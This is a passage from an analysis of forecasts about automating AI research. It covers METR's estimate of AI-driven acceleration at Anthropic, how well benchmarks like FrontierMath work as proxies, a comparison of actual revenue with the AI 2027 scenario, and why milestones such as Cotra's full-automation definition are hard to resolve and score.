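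High scores on programming and research-engineering tasks came before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic and attributed mostly to AI. It's hard to say how much those scores helped to predict the acceleration, because nearly every measure of AI was rising at the same time.

Mathematics is the best example of success on a proxy carrying over to real work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and making original discoveries, but the gap turned out to be small. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since mathematicians can check a proof once they have it, while a company often can't tell whether it chose the right research direction until much later.

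In the AI 2027 scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd estimates that overall progress has been slower than in the scenario, at 70% to 90% of its pace. A forecaster who relied on revenue alone would therefore have thought AI research was closer to automation than the other evidence suggests.

The milestones will be hard to score when they come due. The pilot study's question about a threefold acceleration runs until the start of 2029, and resolving it requires an estimate of how fast effective compute grew. When models differ too much for any one benchmark to compare them, the organisers rely on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge their relative economic value. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses a capabilities index rather than effective compute, so it can't settle the question.

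It is also hard to tell whether Cotra's definition of full automation has been met. She gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by no more than about a quarter. No company is likely to try this. Even if everyone agrees that full automation hasn't happened by then, a forecaster who said 1% will have done only slightly better than one who said 10%. It would take about 30 independent cases of this kind, all ending without automation, to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1, and the automation of AI research is a single case.
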